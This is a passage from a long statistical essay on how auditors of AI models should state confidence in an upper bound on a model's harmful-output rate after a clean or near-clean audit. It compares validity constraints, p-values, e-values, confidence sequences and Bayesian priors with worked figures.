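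That doubt still applies to audits, because squared error penalizes a confidence that is 5 points too high as much as one that is 5 points too low, while a regulator deciding whether to release a model may worry much more about the first. The choice of score matters most for extreme reports. Reporting 100% confidence in a wrong bound gives a penalty of 1 under squared error but an infinite penalty under a logarithmic score, where the penalty for a wrong bound is −ln(1 − g).

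Casella wants a report that satisfies both Bayesians and frequentists. It should equal the posterior probability that the interval is right under some prior, which may be improper (have infinite total weight). It should also have a long-run guarantee, such as the validity constraint. If no report meets both requirements, Casella puts sound conditional inference first and would accept a weaker long-run guarantee, such as the lowest average confidence the method reports for any true value.

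Casella also discusses Lindsay's simpler proposal to attach two confidence figures to each interval, one unconditional and one conditional. Casella finds this sensible but expects practitioners to prefer a single number. For a safety audit, two figures may be worth the inconvenience, because the regulator who sets the rule and the customer who reads one report need different figures.

### Applying the idea to the exact upper bound

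None of these results concerns binomial or Poisson counts, so the analysis below is our own. We use the clean audit of 3,000 outputs and, for general statements, the Poisson approximation.

The auditor reports the exact 95% upper bound with a confidence g(x) that depends on the count x. A valid g cannot be above 95% for some counts without being below 95% for others. Lu and Berger found a valid report for recentred spheres that is never below 95% and sometimes above it, but the coverage of those spheres is above 95% for every true value. The coverage of the upper bound falls towards 95% as the true rate approaches any possible bound from above. Suppose g is at least 95% for every count and higher for at least one. Every count has some chance of occurring when the true rate is near 0.0998%, which is one of the possible bounds, so the average of g there is above 95% by a fixed margin. Just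 above 0.0998%, coverage is arbitrarily close to 95%, so the average of g exceeds the coverage, which a valid report does not allow.

The auditor can still trade confidence between counts. Suppose g is 100% after a clean audit and some lower figure c after any other result. Just above 0.0998%, 5% of audits are clean, so validity requires

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × c ≤ 0.95

which gives c ≤ 18/19, or 94.7%. At higher rates clean audits are rarer, so the average report is lower still, while coverage never falls below 95%. At lower rates every bound is right. The report is therefore valid at every rate. An auditor could claim certainty after every clean audit, take a quarter of a percentage point off the confidence after every other result, and satisfy the constraint.

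The claim of certainty is absurd, since a clean audit of 3,000 outputs can't prove that the rate is below 0.0998%. Among the 2,000 models of the earlier example, half with a rate of 1.2 per 1,000 and half with 0.5, the average stated confidence would be 95.4% and 98.6% of the bounds would be right, so the method easily passes the long-run check. But the auditors would state 100% confidence after each of the 250 clean audits, and 27 of those bounds would be wrong.

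An auditor cannot make the opposite trade, reporting less confidence after a clean audit in return for more after other results, even though it would warn readers about clean audits and the permitted trade is misleading. As the true rate rises, low counts become rare much faster than higher ones. At high rates, lower confidence after a clean audit therefore has almost no effect on the average, while extra confidence after, say, two harmful outputs has a much larger effect. So extra confidence at one count must be offset by lower confidence at some higher count. An auditor may cautiously report 89% after a clean audit, but this does not permit a figure above 95% after any other result.

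An established method also estimates 100% coverage after a clean audit. Loh (1987), in *Calibrating Confidence Coefficients*, estimates a method's true coverage by simulating new samples from a distribution fitted to the data. This corrects a nominal level that may be wrong for the whole method, whereas estimated confidence concerns whether one interval is right. Loh's method works reasonably well for the continuous measurements in the paper. Heavy-tailed data reduced the true coverage of one nominal 90% interval to 68%, and Loh's estimate averaged 81%.

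After a clean audit, however, the fitted distribution contains no harmful outputs. Every simulated audit is therefore clean, every simulated bound is above the fitted rate of zero, and the estimated coverage is 100%. The estimated coverage is also 100% after one or two harmful outputs, because the fitted rates are still below 0.0998%. After three, the fitted rate is 0.1% and the estimated coverage drops to 95.03%. An auditor who reports these figures as confidence in the bound breaks the validity constraint, because they never fall below 95% and are often higher.

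### Which requirement excludes the 100% report?

Requiring a good squared-error score as well, which Berger mentions as a possible second condition, does not resolve the problem. The table gives the risk of the two reports at three true rates.

| True rate | Always 95% | 100% after zero, 94.7% otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0025 | 0.0007 |
| 0.05% | 0.0025 | 0.0022 |
| 0.12% | 0.0270 | 0.0300 |

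The 100% report scores better for safe models and worse for a model whose rate is slightly above the lowest bound. No other valid report scores at least as well at every rate. Such a report would have to give 100% after a clean audit, because near a rate of zero almost all audits are clean and their bounds are right. Just above 0.0998%, the constraint would then limit its average over the other counts to 94.7%. The bounds from those counts are all right at that rate, so a lower average would increase the squared error, and so would different figures for different counts. It would therefore have to be the same report. A similar argument shows that the constant 95% is admissible among valid reports, as it is in Hwang and Brown's problem. Both reports therefore meet their criterion, which provides no basis for preferring the sensible one.

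Betting tests are another candidate. *Confidences in Hypotheses* (Bornholt, 2021) ranks Robinson's requirements from strictest to weakest: no semi-relevant bets, admissibility under squared error among all reports, no relevant bets, and no super-relevant bets. A super-relevant strategy earns at least a fixed average amount per round whatever the true value, while a relevant one need only earn a fixed amount per unit staked. Bornholt adopts the weakest requirement for a method that compares two hypotheses, partly because the stricter ones would rule out the ordinary *t* interval.

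The 100% report meets the weakest requirement. When the rate is near zero, almost every audit is clean and has a correct bound, so no bet for or against the report earns more than a negligible amount per round. The report also meets the more usual requirement, that there be no negatively biased relevant subset, because every bound is correct at low rates.

Paula does have a relevant bet in the other direction. She can bet that the bound is right whenever an audit finds at least one harmful output. In these audits, the bound is right at least 95% of the time at every rate above zero, but the auditor states only 94.7%, so she can profit. If the auditor always stated 95%, the same bet would have no fixed margin, because coverage in this group approaches 95% as the rate rises. Forbidding relevant bets in both directions therefore excludes the 100% report.

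The report is also inadmissible among all reports, for the same reason. Raising its figure from 94.7% to 95% after every audit that is not clean lowers the risk at every rate above zero. But the improved report, 100% after a clean audit and 95% otherwise, violates the validity constraint. It also barely helps the reader, because the false certainty after a clean audit remains.

The real problem is that an estimated confidence of 100% is too high when there has been no harmful output, but these two exclusions are based on 94.7% being slightly too low after one. Casella and Brown both regard understated confidence as the less serious fault.

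Casella's double requirement applies to the 100% figure. If the report is a posterior probability and equals 100% after a clean audit, the prior must give no weight to rates above 0.0998%, because any such rate below 100% could produce a clean audit. The bounds for higher counts are all above 0.0998%, so the posterior probability that they are right would also be 100%. No prior can therefore give 100% after a clean audit and 94.7% after higher counts.

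| Requirement | Excludes the 100% report? |
|---|---|
| Validity constraint | No |
| Lowest possible risk among valid reports | No |
| No super-relevant bets | No |
| No negatively biased relevant subset | No |
| No relevant bets in either direction | Yes, because 94.7% is too low |
| Lowest possible risk among all reports | Yes, because 94.7% is too low |
| A posterior probability for some prior | Yes, because 100% does not fit with 94.7% |

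"Lowest possible risk" here means that no rival is at least as good at every rate and better at some.

The constant 95% passes Casella's test in the Poisson approximation, because it is the posterior probability for every count under a uniform prior on the expected number of harmful outputs. This prior is improper, and only an improper prior can work here. With a proper prior, the stated confidence and the coverage have the same average over the prior, so a valid report would have to match the coverage at essentially every rate to which the prior gives weight. That is impossible if the prior covers rates on both sides of 0.0998%, because coverage jumps there from 100% to 95%, while the average confidence stated by any report changes smoothly with the rate.

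However, Casella's two requirements together exclude little more than a report of exactly 100%. Suppose a prior gives a large weight to a rate of exactly zero, and otherwise weights each expected number of harmful outputs in proportion to its size. With enough weight on zero, the posterior probability that the bound is right is 99.9% after a clean audit, 85.2% after one harmful output and 87.3% after two, and it rises towards 95% for higher counts. Reporting this probability is valid because its average is below 95% at every rate above 0.0998%. The report meets both requirements, even though it gives almost complete confidence in the bound after a clean audit.

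*A frequentist framework of inductive reasoning* similarly criticizes squared-error admissibility as a weak condition for estimating whether a hypothesis is true, because posterior probabilities from a wide class of priors satisfy it whatever their long-run performance. Adding a long-run condition does not help much with the upper bound, because the estimated confidence after a clean audit can still range from 95% to almost 100% for the same data. The 99.9% comes almost entirely from the prior weight on a rate of zero, and an auditor who reports it needs evidence for that weight from outside the audit.

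## Can the confidence level be fixed after the count is seen?

When a regulation or contract names a threshold, the auditor needs to state a confidence level for a fixed claim, such as "the harmful rate is below 1 in 1,000". The confidence level then changes with the count, whereas for an ordinary upper bound the confidence level is fixed and the bound changes.

The usual method is to find the confidence level at which the upper bound would be exactly 0.1%. For an audit of 3,000 outputs, this gives:

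| Harmful outputs counted | Chance of a count this low if the rate is 0.1% | Stated confidence that the rate is below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 19.9% | 80.1% |
| 2 | 42.3% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 64.7% | 35.3% |

The middle column is the p-value for the hypothesis that the rate is at least 0.1%. The confidence is one minus the p-value.

Repeating the calculation for every possible threshold gives a confidence distribution. After one harmful output in 3,000, the confidence is 26% that the rate is below 0.033%, 80% that it is below 0.1% and 95% that it is below 0.158%. Hjort and Schweder (2026) present such distributions in *Confidence distributions and related themes* as a way to get something like a Bayesian posterior without a prior. They combine six trials of the drug lidocaine in heart attack patients and obtain a p-value of 0.021 for the hypothesis that the drug does not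 increase deaths. They read this as 2.1% "epistemic confidence" in that hypothesis.

### What the stated confidence guarantees

If the true rate is 0.1% or more, the claim is false, and the auditor has at most a 5% chance of stating 95% or more confidence in it. The chance of stating 80% or more is at most 20%, and so on for every level. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, uses the general standard that a false claim should receive confidence of 1 − α or more with probability at most α.

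For counts, Hjort and Schweder include only half the probability of the observed count, as in the mid-P method. In our audit, this raises the confidence from 95.0% to 97.5% after a clean result, and from 80.1% to 87.6% after one harmful output. These figures fail Martin's standard. A model with a rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of a clean audit, and therefore of being assigned 97.5% confidence, but the standard allows only a 2.5% chance of this.

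Even the uncorrected distribution meets the standard only for some kinds of claim. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) defines a failure called false confidence, in which a method is almost certain to assign high confidence to a particular false claim. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the claim is that it lies outside the range from 0.099% to 0.101%. We calculate that the confidence distribution gives this false claim at least 98.6% confidence, whatever the count. Martin accepts that such cases are obvious, but also finds less obvious ones. In one, two unknown means have a true distance from zero of 1, and the usual posterior always gives more than 60% probability to the false claim that the distance is greater than 1. An auditor can safely read a confidence distribution at a threshold named in advance, but can't safely treat it as a probability distribution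 that answers every question about the rate.

### Why the validity constraint allows only zero

The validity constraint requires that average reported confidence not exceed coverage at any true rate. It is stricter than Martin's standard and rules out reporting any positive confidence in a fixed claim.

To prove this, let g(x) be the confidence that the auditor reports in "the rate is below 0.1%" after a count of x, and suppose the true rate is 0.12%. The claim is false in every possible audit, so its coverage is zero. The constraint then requires

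g(0)P(0) + g(1)P(1) + … + g(3000)P(3000) ≤ 0

where P(x) is the probability of a count of x at that rate. Confidence cannot be negative, and every count has a positive probability, so g(x) must be zero for every count.

The usual figures of 95%, 80% and 58% are therefore far from valid in this sense. We calculate that at a rate of exactly 0.1%, the average stated confidence in the false claim is about 42%. An upper bound can satisfy the constraint because it changes with the count and can therefore be right in most audits at every rate, whereas a fixed claim is either right in all audits of a model or wrong in all of them.

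### Choosing a level that suits the data

An auditor who reports 95%, 80% or 58% depending on the count is choosing the confidence level after seeing the data. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025), in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, describe an epidemiologist who does the same in a drug trial. She rejects the hypothesis "at level 0.01" if the p-value is 0.01 and "at level 0.05" if it is 0.05. If she would do this for any p-value up to 0.10, her real error rate is 10%, whichever level she reports.

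Likewise, suppose an auditor publishes the claim that a model's rate is below 0.1% whenever the confidence is at least 80%. If the rate is exactly 0.1%, the auditor has a 19.9% chance of publishing this false claim. In a quarter of those cases, the auditor reports 95% confidence. Readers may then take the auditor's error rate to be 5%, when it is about four times as high.

*Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (Koning, 2023) measures the problem by dividing the actual error rate at each reported level by the level itself, a ratio that should be at most 1. In one example, a researcher uses the 1% level if the p-value is 0.01 or less, and the 5% level otherwise. When the hypothesis is true, every report at the 1% level is a false rejection, because the researcher uses that level only when the p-value is low enough to reject. The ratio is then 100. At the 5% level it is 0.81,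 and the average, weighted by how often each level is used, is 1.8. If the researcher always rejects at a level equal to the p-value, the average is infinite for a continuous p-value. For our audit of 3,000 outputs, it is finite but about 3 at a rate of 0.1%.

Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, shows how this affects decisions. Suppose a health authority can choose among three vaccination campaigns, which would cost 20, 100 or 500 units if the vaccine did not work. It wants its average loss from a useless vaccine to be at most 1 unit, so it picks the largest campaign for which the p-value times the cost is no more than 1. If the vaccine is useless, the average loss is

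0.04 × 20 + 0.008 × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6

or 2.6 times the limit. In another of Grünwald's examples, the data also influence which campaign the authority considers, and the average loss is 3 times the limit. With more options it can grow without bound.

### E-values

An e-value is a measure of evidence that remains usable when someone chooses the confidence level after seeing the count. It is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. It is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bet does not make money on average, so a large payout is evidence against the hypothesis. The chance of a payout of $20 or more when the hypothesis is true is at most 5%, because a higher chance would push the average above $1.

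We test the hypothesis that the rate is at least 0.1%. To construct an e-value, the auditor picks a lower rate q before seeing the data, then divides the probability of the data at rate q by their probability at 0.1%. Each harmless output multiplies the e-value by (1 − q)/0.999, and each harmful one multiplies it by q/0.001. The average e-value is 1 if the rate is exactly 0.1%, and lower if the rate is higher. In our example, one auditor picks q = 0 and another picks q = 0.025%, a quarter of the threshold.

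| Harmful outputs counted | p-value | E-value, bet on zero | E-value, bet on 0.025% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 20.1 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 0.199 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.423 | 0 | 0.6 |

The bet on zero reproduces the ordinary 95% test: its value is 20 after a clean audit and zero otherwise. Grünwald notes that any test at a fixed level can take this form, with a payout of 1/α if the test rejects and nothing otherwise. But if a model's rate were 0.05%, half the threshold, this bet would lose 78% of the time. The bet on 0.025% is worth less after a clean audit but keeps some value after one harmful output.

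E-values are also easy to combine. An auditor who put half the stake on each bet would get the average of the two e-values, which is 14.8 after a clean audit and 1.2 after one harmful output. Auditors can also multiply e-values from independent audits. With the bet on 0.025%, a clean audit followed by an audit with one harmful output gives 9.5 × 2.4, or about 23.

The guarantee for levels chosen afterwards works as follows. After seeing the count, the auditor may pick any level α, for any reason, but may make the claim only if the e-value is at least 1/α. Give each false claim a penalty of 1/α, so that a false claim at the 5% level costs 20 and one at the 10% level costs 10. The penalty is never more than the e-value, and the e-value averages at most 1 when the claim is false. Therefore

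average of (1/α if the auditor makes a false claim, 0 otherwise) ≤ 1

Koning requires the ratio of actual to stated error to be at most 1 on average, and proves that every method with this guarantee amounts to using an e-value.

Choosing the level after seeing the count requires stronger evidence. For a normal measurement whose mean is either 0 or 1, Koning compares the usual 5% test, which rejects when the likelihood ratio exceeds about 3.14, with the e-value rule, which requires a ratio of 20. In our audit, the bet on 0.025% does not support a claim at the 5% level even if all 3,000 outputs are harmless. It would need about 4,000 harmless outputs.

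The same method gives upper bounds whose confidence level the auditor can choose after seeing the count. For each possible rate, the auditor bets that the true rate is a quarter as large, and the bound is the rate at which the e-value reaches 1/α. At the 95% level, the bound is 0.133% after a clean audit and 0.195% after one harmful output, compared with exact bounds of 0.100% and 0.158%. In Grünwald's example with normally distributed measurements, the e-value interval is about 1.4 times as wide as the standard one.

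### What 1/e means

With the bet on 0.025%, a clean audit gives an e-value of 9.5, so 1/e is 10.5%. This is the lowest level at which the auditor may make the claim under the guarantee above. It is also a valid p-value in the ordinary sense, though a conservative one.

In Grünwald's interpretation, which is the most practical, the e-value limits how much a decision-maker may risk on the claim. Suppose a company accepts an average loss of $1 million from releasing models that are at or above the threshold. After an e-value of 9.5, it may make a decision that would cost up to $9.5 million if the claim were false, even if nobody had thought of that decision before the audit.

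However, 1/e is not the probability that the claim is false, and it does not limit the share of false claims among those with the same e-value. Grünwald warns against both readings. In the example of the 2,000 models, the bet on zero has a 1/e of 5.0% after every clean audit, but 11% of the clean audits come from models above the threshold.

Reporting 1 − 1/e as a confidence also violates the validity constraint. With the bet on 0.025%, the reports would be 89% after a clean audit, 58% after one harmful output and zero after more. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the average report is about 13%, lower than the 42% from p-values but above the zero that the constraint allows. Koning proves a parallel result for levels. If the error rate must be no higher than the reported level for each level separately, rather than on average, the only permissible method never makes a claim at any level below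 100%.

### Fixing the answer and estimating its coverage

A related problem arises in conformal prediction, a machine learning method that uses examples with known labels to produce a set of possible labels for a new case, such as a list of diagnoses for a patient. The set contains the right label with a preset probability, but it may be too large to be useful. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) reverses the procedure. The user fixes the size of the set, for example at three diagnoses, and the method finds the corresponding error level.

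Gauthier and colleagues build on *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025), which used e-values to allow error levels that depend on the data. Their exact guarantee, like Koning's, is that the average ratio is at most 1. From this they derive a simpler statement, that the set contains the right label with probability at least one minus the average error level. The derivation replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages, so the statement is approximate, but it is accurate when the level varies little. To estimate the average level, they treat each labelled example in turn as the new case, calculate its level from the others, and average the results.

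They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten classes, with sets of one, two or three labels and between 100 and 5,000 labelled examples. Over 200 runs of each combination, the sets contained the right label more often than the average level implied. But the level for a single run sometimes implied higher coverage than the true coverage, especially with few examples.

An auditor can't copy this method directly, even though a fixed claim resembles a fixed set. Conformal prediction uses many examples with known answers, whereas an audit concerns one unknown rate. The levels also vary too much for the approximation to work. With the bet on 0.025%, the level is 10.5% after a clean audit, 42% after one harmful output, and above 100% after two.

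An organisation that had measured the rates of many similar models with much larger samples could count how often "below 1 in 1,000" was true after a clean audit of 3,000. Gauthier and colleagues point out that in the simplest version of their problem, with independent cases and a constant set size, counting the misses in this way is enough without e-values.

### Sampling until the result looks good

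Auditors may also choose the sample size after seeing some of the data. Suppose a model's rate is exactly 0.1%, and an auditor keeps sampling until the ordinary 95% upper bound falls to 0.1%. This happens at about 3,000 outputs if none is harmful, 4,740 if one is and 6,300 if two are. We calculate that the chance of a false claim is 5.0% if the auditor gives up after 3,000 outputs, 7.6% after 4,740, 9.4% after 6,300, 11.9% after 9,150 and 100% if the auditor never gives up. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) warn generally about watching a p-value while data come in, in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

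The e-values in our example avoid this problem because the auditor can update them after every output. If the rate is 0.1% or more, the average payout when the auditor stops is at most 1, whatever rule the auditor uses to decide when to stop. Statisticians call such a sequence of e-values an e-process. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) states Ville's inequality, which implies that at such rates the chance of the payout ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore watch the payout continuously and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

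| Harmful outputs so far | Outputs needed, size fixed in advance | Outputs needed, bet on 0.025%, stopping at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3,990 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 5,840 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 7,690 |

This would guard against developers who draw fresh samples until one is clean. Under the e-value rule, a model at or above the threshold has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however many samples its developer draws. But the developer must carry the payout over from one sample to the next, because resetting it to 1 after a bad run would again let developers keep trying until they pass.

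### Upper bounds valid at any stopping time

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals or bounds, one for each sample size, with at least the stated probability that all of them are correct. The auditor can therefore stop at any point and report the current bound. *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio* (2021) traces the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967.

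*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses a simple method to divide the permitted error among the sample sizes. The share for the k-th look at the data is proportional to 1/k², so the total never exceeds 5% however many looks there are. If we apply this to the exact bound and look every 3,000 outputs, the first look gets 3.04% and the second 0.76%. The bound is then 0.116% after 3,000 harmless outputs and 0.081% after 6,000. Looking after every output makes the bound much looser, at 0.65% after 3,000 harmless outputs.

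A formula designed for all rates can be far worse for rare events. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples a model's answers until the observed error rate is clearly above or below a limit. It adds and subtracts a margin of

√[ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n)]

where δ is the permitted error. The margin depends only on the sample size, not on how rare the errors are. With 3,000 harmless outputs and δ = 5%, it gives an upper bound of 3.2%, and reaching 0.1% would take about 3.4 million harmless outputs.

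Bets on a low rate do much better. The e-value bounds of 0.133% after a clean audit and 0.195% after one harmful output already hold at any stopping time. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) gives a method that spreads the stake over many bets, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a single fraction, such as a quarter.

An auditor who can stop at any time still can't choose which cases to test if the claim is about the overall rate. Zhou and colleagues study auditors who look for weaknesses and decide after each result what to test next. They note that such a sample can't measure average performance because it favours difficult cases. Instead, they test whether every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of the inputs reaches a minimum score. In simulations, an auditor who already knew the weak subgroup could show the failure with 15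 to 25 cases.

Showing that no such subgroup exists is harder. Passing such an audit shows only that one auditor's strategy found no failure, and in the simulations, systems with a real weakness often passed when the strategy was poor. Zhou and colleagues also prove that the auditor must set a budget of cases and use it up before a pass can mean anything. Until then, if a test is valid at every stopping time, its chance of correctly passing a system cannot exceed its permitted chance of wrongly passing one.

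## Does a prior give a better statement after a clean audit?

Many readers take "95% confidence" to mean a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound. To state such a chance after a clean audit, an auditor needs a prior. The auditor gets the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each rate p by (1 − p)^n, the chance of a clean audit at that rate, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the earlier example of 2,000 models, the posterior probability that the rate is below the bound after a clean audit is 89%.

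That prior came from a known mix of models. Auditors rarely know the mix, and statisticians disagree about what to use instead.

### Neutral priors that disagree

A common prior is a Beta distribution, whose density at *p* is proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1)(1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1). If the audit finds *x* harmful outputs in *n*, the posterior is also a Beta distribution, with *a* + *x* in place of *a* and *b* + *n* − *x* in place of *b*. The prior therefore acts like a record of *a* harmful and *b* harmless outputs from before the audit.

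An auditor who doesn't want to favour any rate can set a = b = 1, the uniform prior. Another popular choice is Jeffreys's prior, a = b = ½. It comes from a rule that gives the same answer whether the statistician works with the rate, its square root or any other scale. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, proposes a = b = ⅓. Once there has been at least one event, this prior makes the true rate about equally likely to be above or below the observed proportion. We calculate these results for the clean audit of 3,000 outputs:

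| Prior | Chance of a rate below 0.1%, before | Same chance, after | 95% upper bound | Average rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 95.0% | 0.100% | 0.033% |
| Jeffreys | 2.0% | 98.6% | 0.064% | 0.017% |
| Kerman | 5.7% | 99.2% | 0.049% | 0.011% |

The uniform prior gives a bound of about 3.0/n and Jeffreys's prior about 1.92/n, roughly a third lower. They differ because a clean audit is almost certain at any rate far below 1/n, so the posterior keeps the prior's proportions among such rates. Jeffreys's prior has twice the density at a rate of 0.01% as at 0.04%, while the uniform prior has the same density at both.

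A larger clean audit lowers both bounds but leaves their ratio unchanged, because for any large n the posterior density of the expected count λ = np is proportional to e^(−λ) under the uniform prior and to e^(−λ)/√λ under the Jeffreys prior.

The uniform prior also implies strange beliefs. Before the audit, it assigns a 0.1% chance to rates below 0.1% and a 50% chance to rates above 50%. But these high rates hardly affect the bound, which depends mainly on the prior's shape among low rates. A prior spread evenly between 0 and 1% gives the same bound, although it assigns a 10% chance to rates below 0.1% before the audit.

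Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, favour the uniform prior, one of only two common noninformative priors that reproduce the rule of three. Frequentist bounds also differ when no events are observed. Looney and McCracken, in *Much Ado About Almost Nothing*, compare eight methods on 70 trials in which dental equipment never disrupted a neurostimulator, and find upper bounds from 3.2% to 5.8%. The uniform prior gives 4.1%, and the exact method, which they prefer, gives 4.2%.

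### Using an upper bound as an estimate

Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that statisticians should be candid about what they know instead of conservative. Their interest began when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The test had given about 13,000 correct negative results and no false positives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 on the false-positive rate. Using that bound as the actual rate, and a prevalence of 1 in 250,000, gives a chance of less than 2% that Casey has the disorder.

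Winkler and colleagues instead used a prior based on medical advice, which gave an average false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and a 5.3% chance of the disorder. The earlier, higher false-positive rate had seemed cautious, but it lowered the estimated chance that the baby was sick.

The same mistake can affect a forecast of harmful outputs. Suppose a new model has a clean audit of 3,000 outputs, and the company expects it to produce a million more. The expected number of harmful outputs is a million times the posterior mean rate, or 333 with the uniform prior and 167 with the Jeffreys prior. Multiplying by the upper bound instead gives 998, three to six times as many.

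Suppose the company's current model has a known rate of 0.05%, or 500 harmful outputs per million. A company that compares 500 with 998 will keep the current model. Under the uniform prior, this choice leads to more harmful outputs on average, because the new model's expected number is 333. The company may still hesitate, since there is a 22% chance that the new model has the higher rate. Winkler and colleagues would have the company weigh that risk using the whole posterior, without inflating the estimate first.

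An upper bound on the rate isn't an upper bound on a future count either. The 95% upper bound on the expected number of harmful outputs in another 3,000 is three, but the actual number also varies by chance. Under the uniform prior, the next audit has an even chance of being clean and a 93.75% chance of having at most three harmful outputs, which is less than 95%. Tuyl and colleagues therefore suggest a "Rule of Four" for future counts.

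### Priors from earlier experience

Winkler and colleagues' main example is a contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old risk. But suppose doctors had expected the new agent's risk to average 0.15%, like the old one's, and were 95% sure that it was below 0.75%. Winkler and colleagues fit a Beta prior to these beliefs, with a = 0.042 and b = 27.96. After the 167 patients, this prior gives an expected risk of 0.022% and a 95% upper bound of 0.11%.

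These results depend on the shape of the prior as well as the two beliefs. We calculate that, before any patient has received the new agent, the fitted prior gives a 66% chance that the risk is below one in a million. A different prior, with a 95% chance that the risk is 0.118% and a 5% chance that it is 0.75%, fits the same two beliefs. After the same trial, it gives an expected risk of 0.13%, six times as high as the fitted prior does. It is difficult to state an honest prior for very low rates when nobody has clear beliefs about them.

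Earlier audits can supply some of the missing information. With a Beta(1, b) prior, the 95% bound after a clean audit of n outputs is about 3/(n + b), so the prior lowers the bound about as much as b more harmless outputs would. If the prior mean is 0.05%, b is about 2,000, and the bound after 3,000 harmless outputs falls from 0.100% to 0.060%.

The auditor must also decide how much weight to give the old evidence. Suppose an audit of a model's previous version found two harmful outputs in 10,000. Starting from a uniform prior, we calculate that the bound for the new version after its clean audit is 0.048% if the old outputs count in full, 0.084% if each counts as a tenth of a new one, and 0.100% if they don't count at all. An organisation with records of how rates changed between versions could use them to set the weight. Otherwise the auditor has to rely on judgement, which is risky if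 the new version can fail in new ways.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only part of a prior. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) points out that choosing a full family of distributions is questionable when the data contain no failures. Infinitely many priors fit what the assessor knows, and the method gives the least favourable answer across all of them.

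For example, suppose an auditor's only belief is that there is a probability θ that the model's rate is at most 0.01%, and the claim is that the rate is at most 0.1%. The least favourable prior puts θ at exactly 0.01% and the rest just above 0.1%, where the claim is false but a clean audit is as likely as possible. After a clean audit, the probability of the claim is then

θ(0.9999)^n / [θ(0.9999)^n + (1 − θ)(0.999)^n]

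With n = 3,000, we calculate that this is 98.4% if θ is 80%, 93.7% if θ is 50% and 62% if θ is 10%. These minimums hold for anyone who shares the stated belief, whatever else they believe about the rate.

The belief has to concern a rate well below the threshold. If the auditor believes only that the rate has an even chance of being at most 0.1%, the least favourable prior puts half its weight at 0.1% and half just above it. No audit can distinguish these rates, so the probability that the rate is at most 0.1% stays at 50% however many harmless outputs the auditor sees.

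This caution can greatly increase the testing required. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants a 99% probability that software will handle its next 46 tasks without failure. A uniform prior requires 4,602 failure-free tasks. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, the least favourable prior with those probabilities requires 46,861. For some choices of ranges, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure.

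Salako and Muhammad stress that this conservatism is relative, because the least favourable prior changes with the data and the claim. Winkler and colleagues objected that a figure can be conservative for one purpose and unsafe for another. This approach partly answers them, because the assessor finds the worst case separately for each purpose. The result still depends on the stated beliefs, however, and Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that these have a strong influence when the reliability target is very high.

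The method can also use evidence from earlier conditions. In a self-driving car example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), the prior confidence is 80%. It rises to 84.4% after 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions. Another 1,000 from the earlier conditions raise it only to 89.9%, and further old evidence adds little. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related approach called confidence bootstrapping, in which developers limit early deployment and use each period of safe operation to support the next.

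### An interval to believe without seeing all the data

A proposal from early 2026 combines features of both schools. Ritmeester (2026), in *Non-parametric finite-sample credible intervals with one-dimensional priors*, asks that a reader who sees a 95% interval, but not the full data, should be able to give it at least a 95% probability. Formally, if S is the reported interval and s its observed value,

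P(the true value is in s, given S = s) ≥ 0.95

An ordinary confidence interval does not have to meet this condition. The condition is demanding for audits because each count gives a different upper bound, so a reader can work out the count from the bound.

Ritmeester's method uses a summary of the data and a prior on the quantity of interest. Suppose a judge gives each output a harm score, and outputs above a cutoff count as harmful. A full Bayesian analysis of the scores needs a prior over all possible score distributions, while Ritmeester's method needs only the count of harmful outputs and a prior on their rate. For a clean audit of 3,000 outputs with a uniform prior, it gives the same 0.0998% bound as before.

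The stated probability holds only for readers who haven't seen the scores. If they learn that 40 outputs scored just below the cutoff, they may reasonably think a higher rate is more likely. The method also gives the probability of the count at each rate, so readers can still try other priors or combine the result with a second audit.

The loss of precision is greater for averages than for rates. For the average of scores between 0 and 1, Ritmeester's 95% interval is about 49% wider in large samples than a standard frequentist interval that makes equally few assumptions. For rates, a prior still determines the answer when the audit finds no events.

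### The dispute over election audits

Election officials have argued over the same choice. In a risk-limiting audit, they read randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they never get it, they count every ballot by hand. A risk limit of 5% means that a wrong outcome has at most a 5% chance of going uncorrected, whatever the true vote was.

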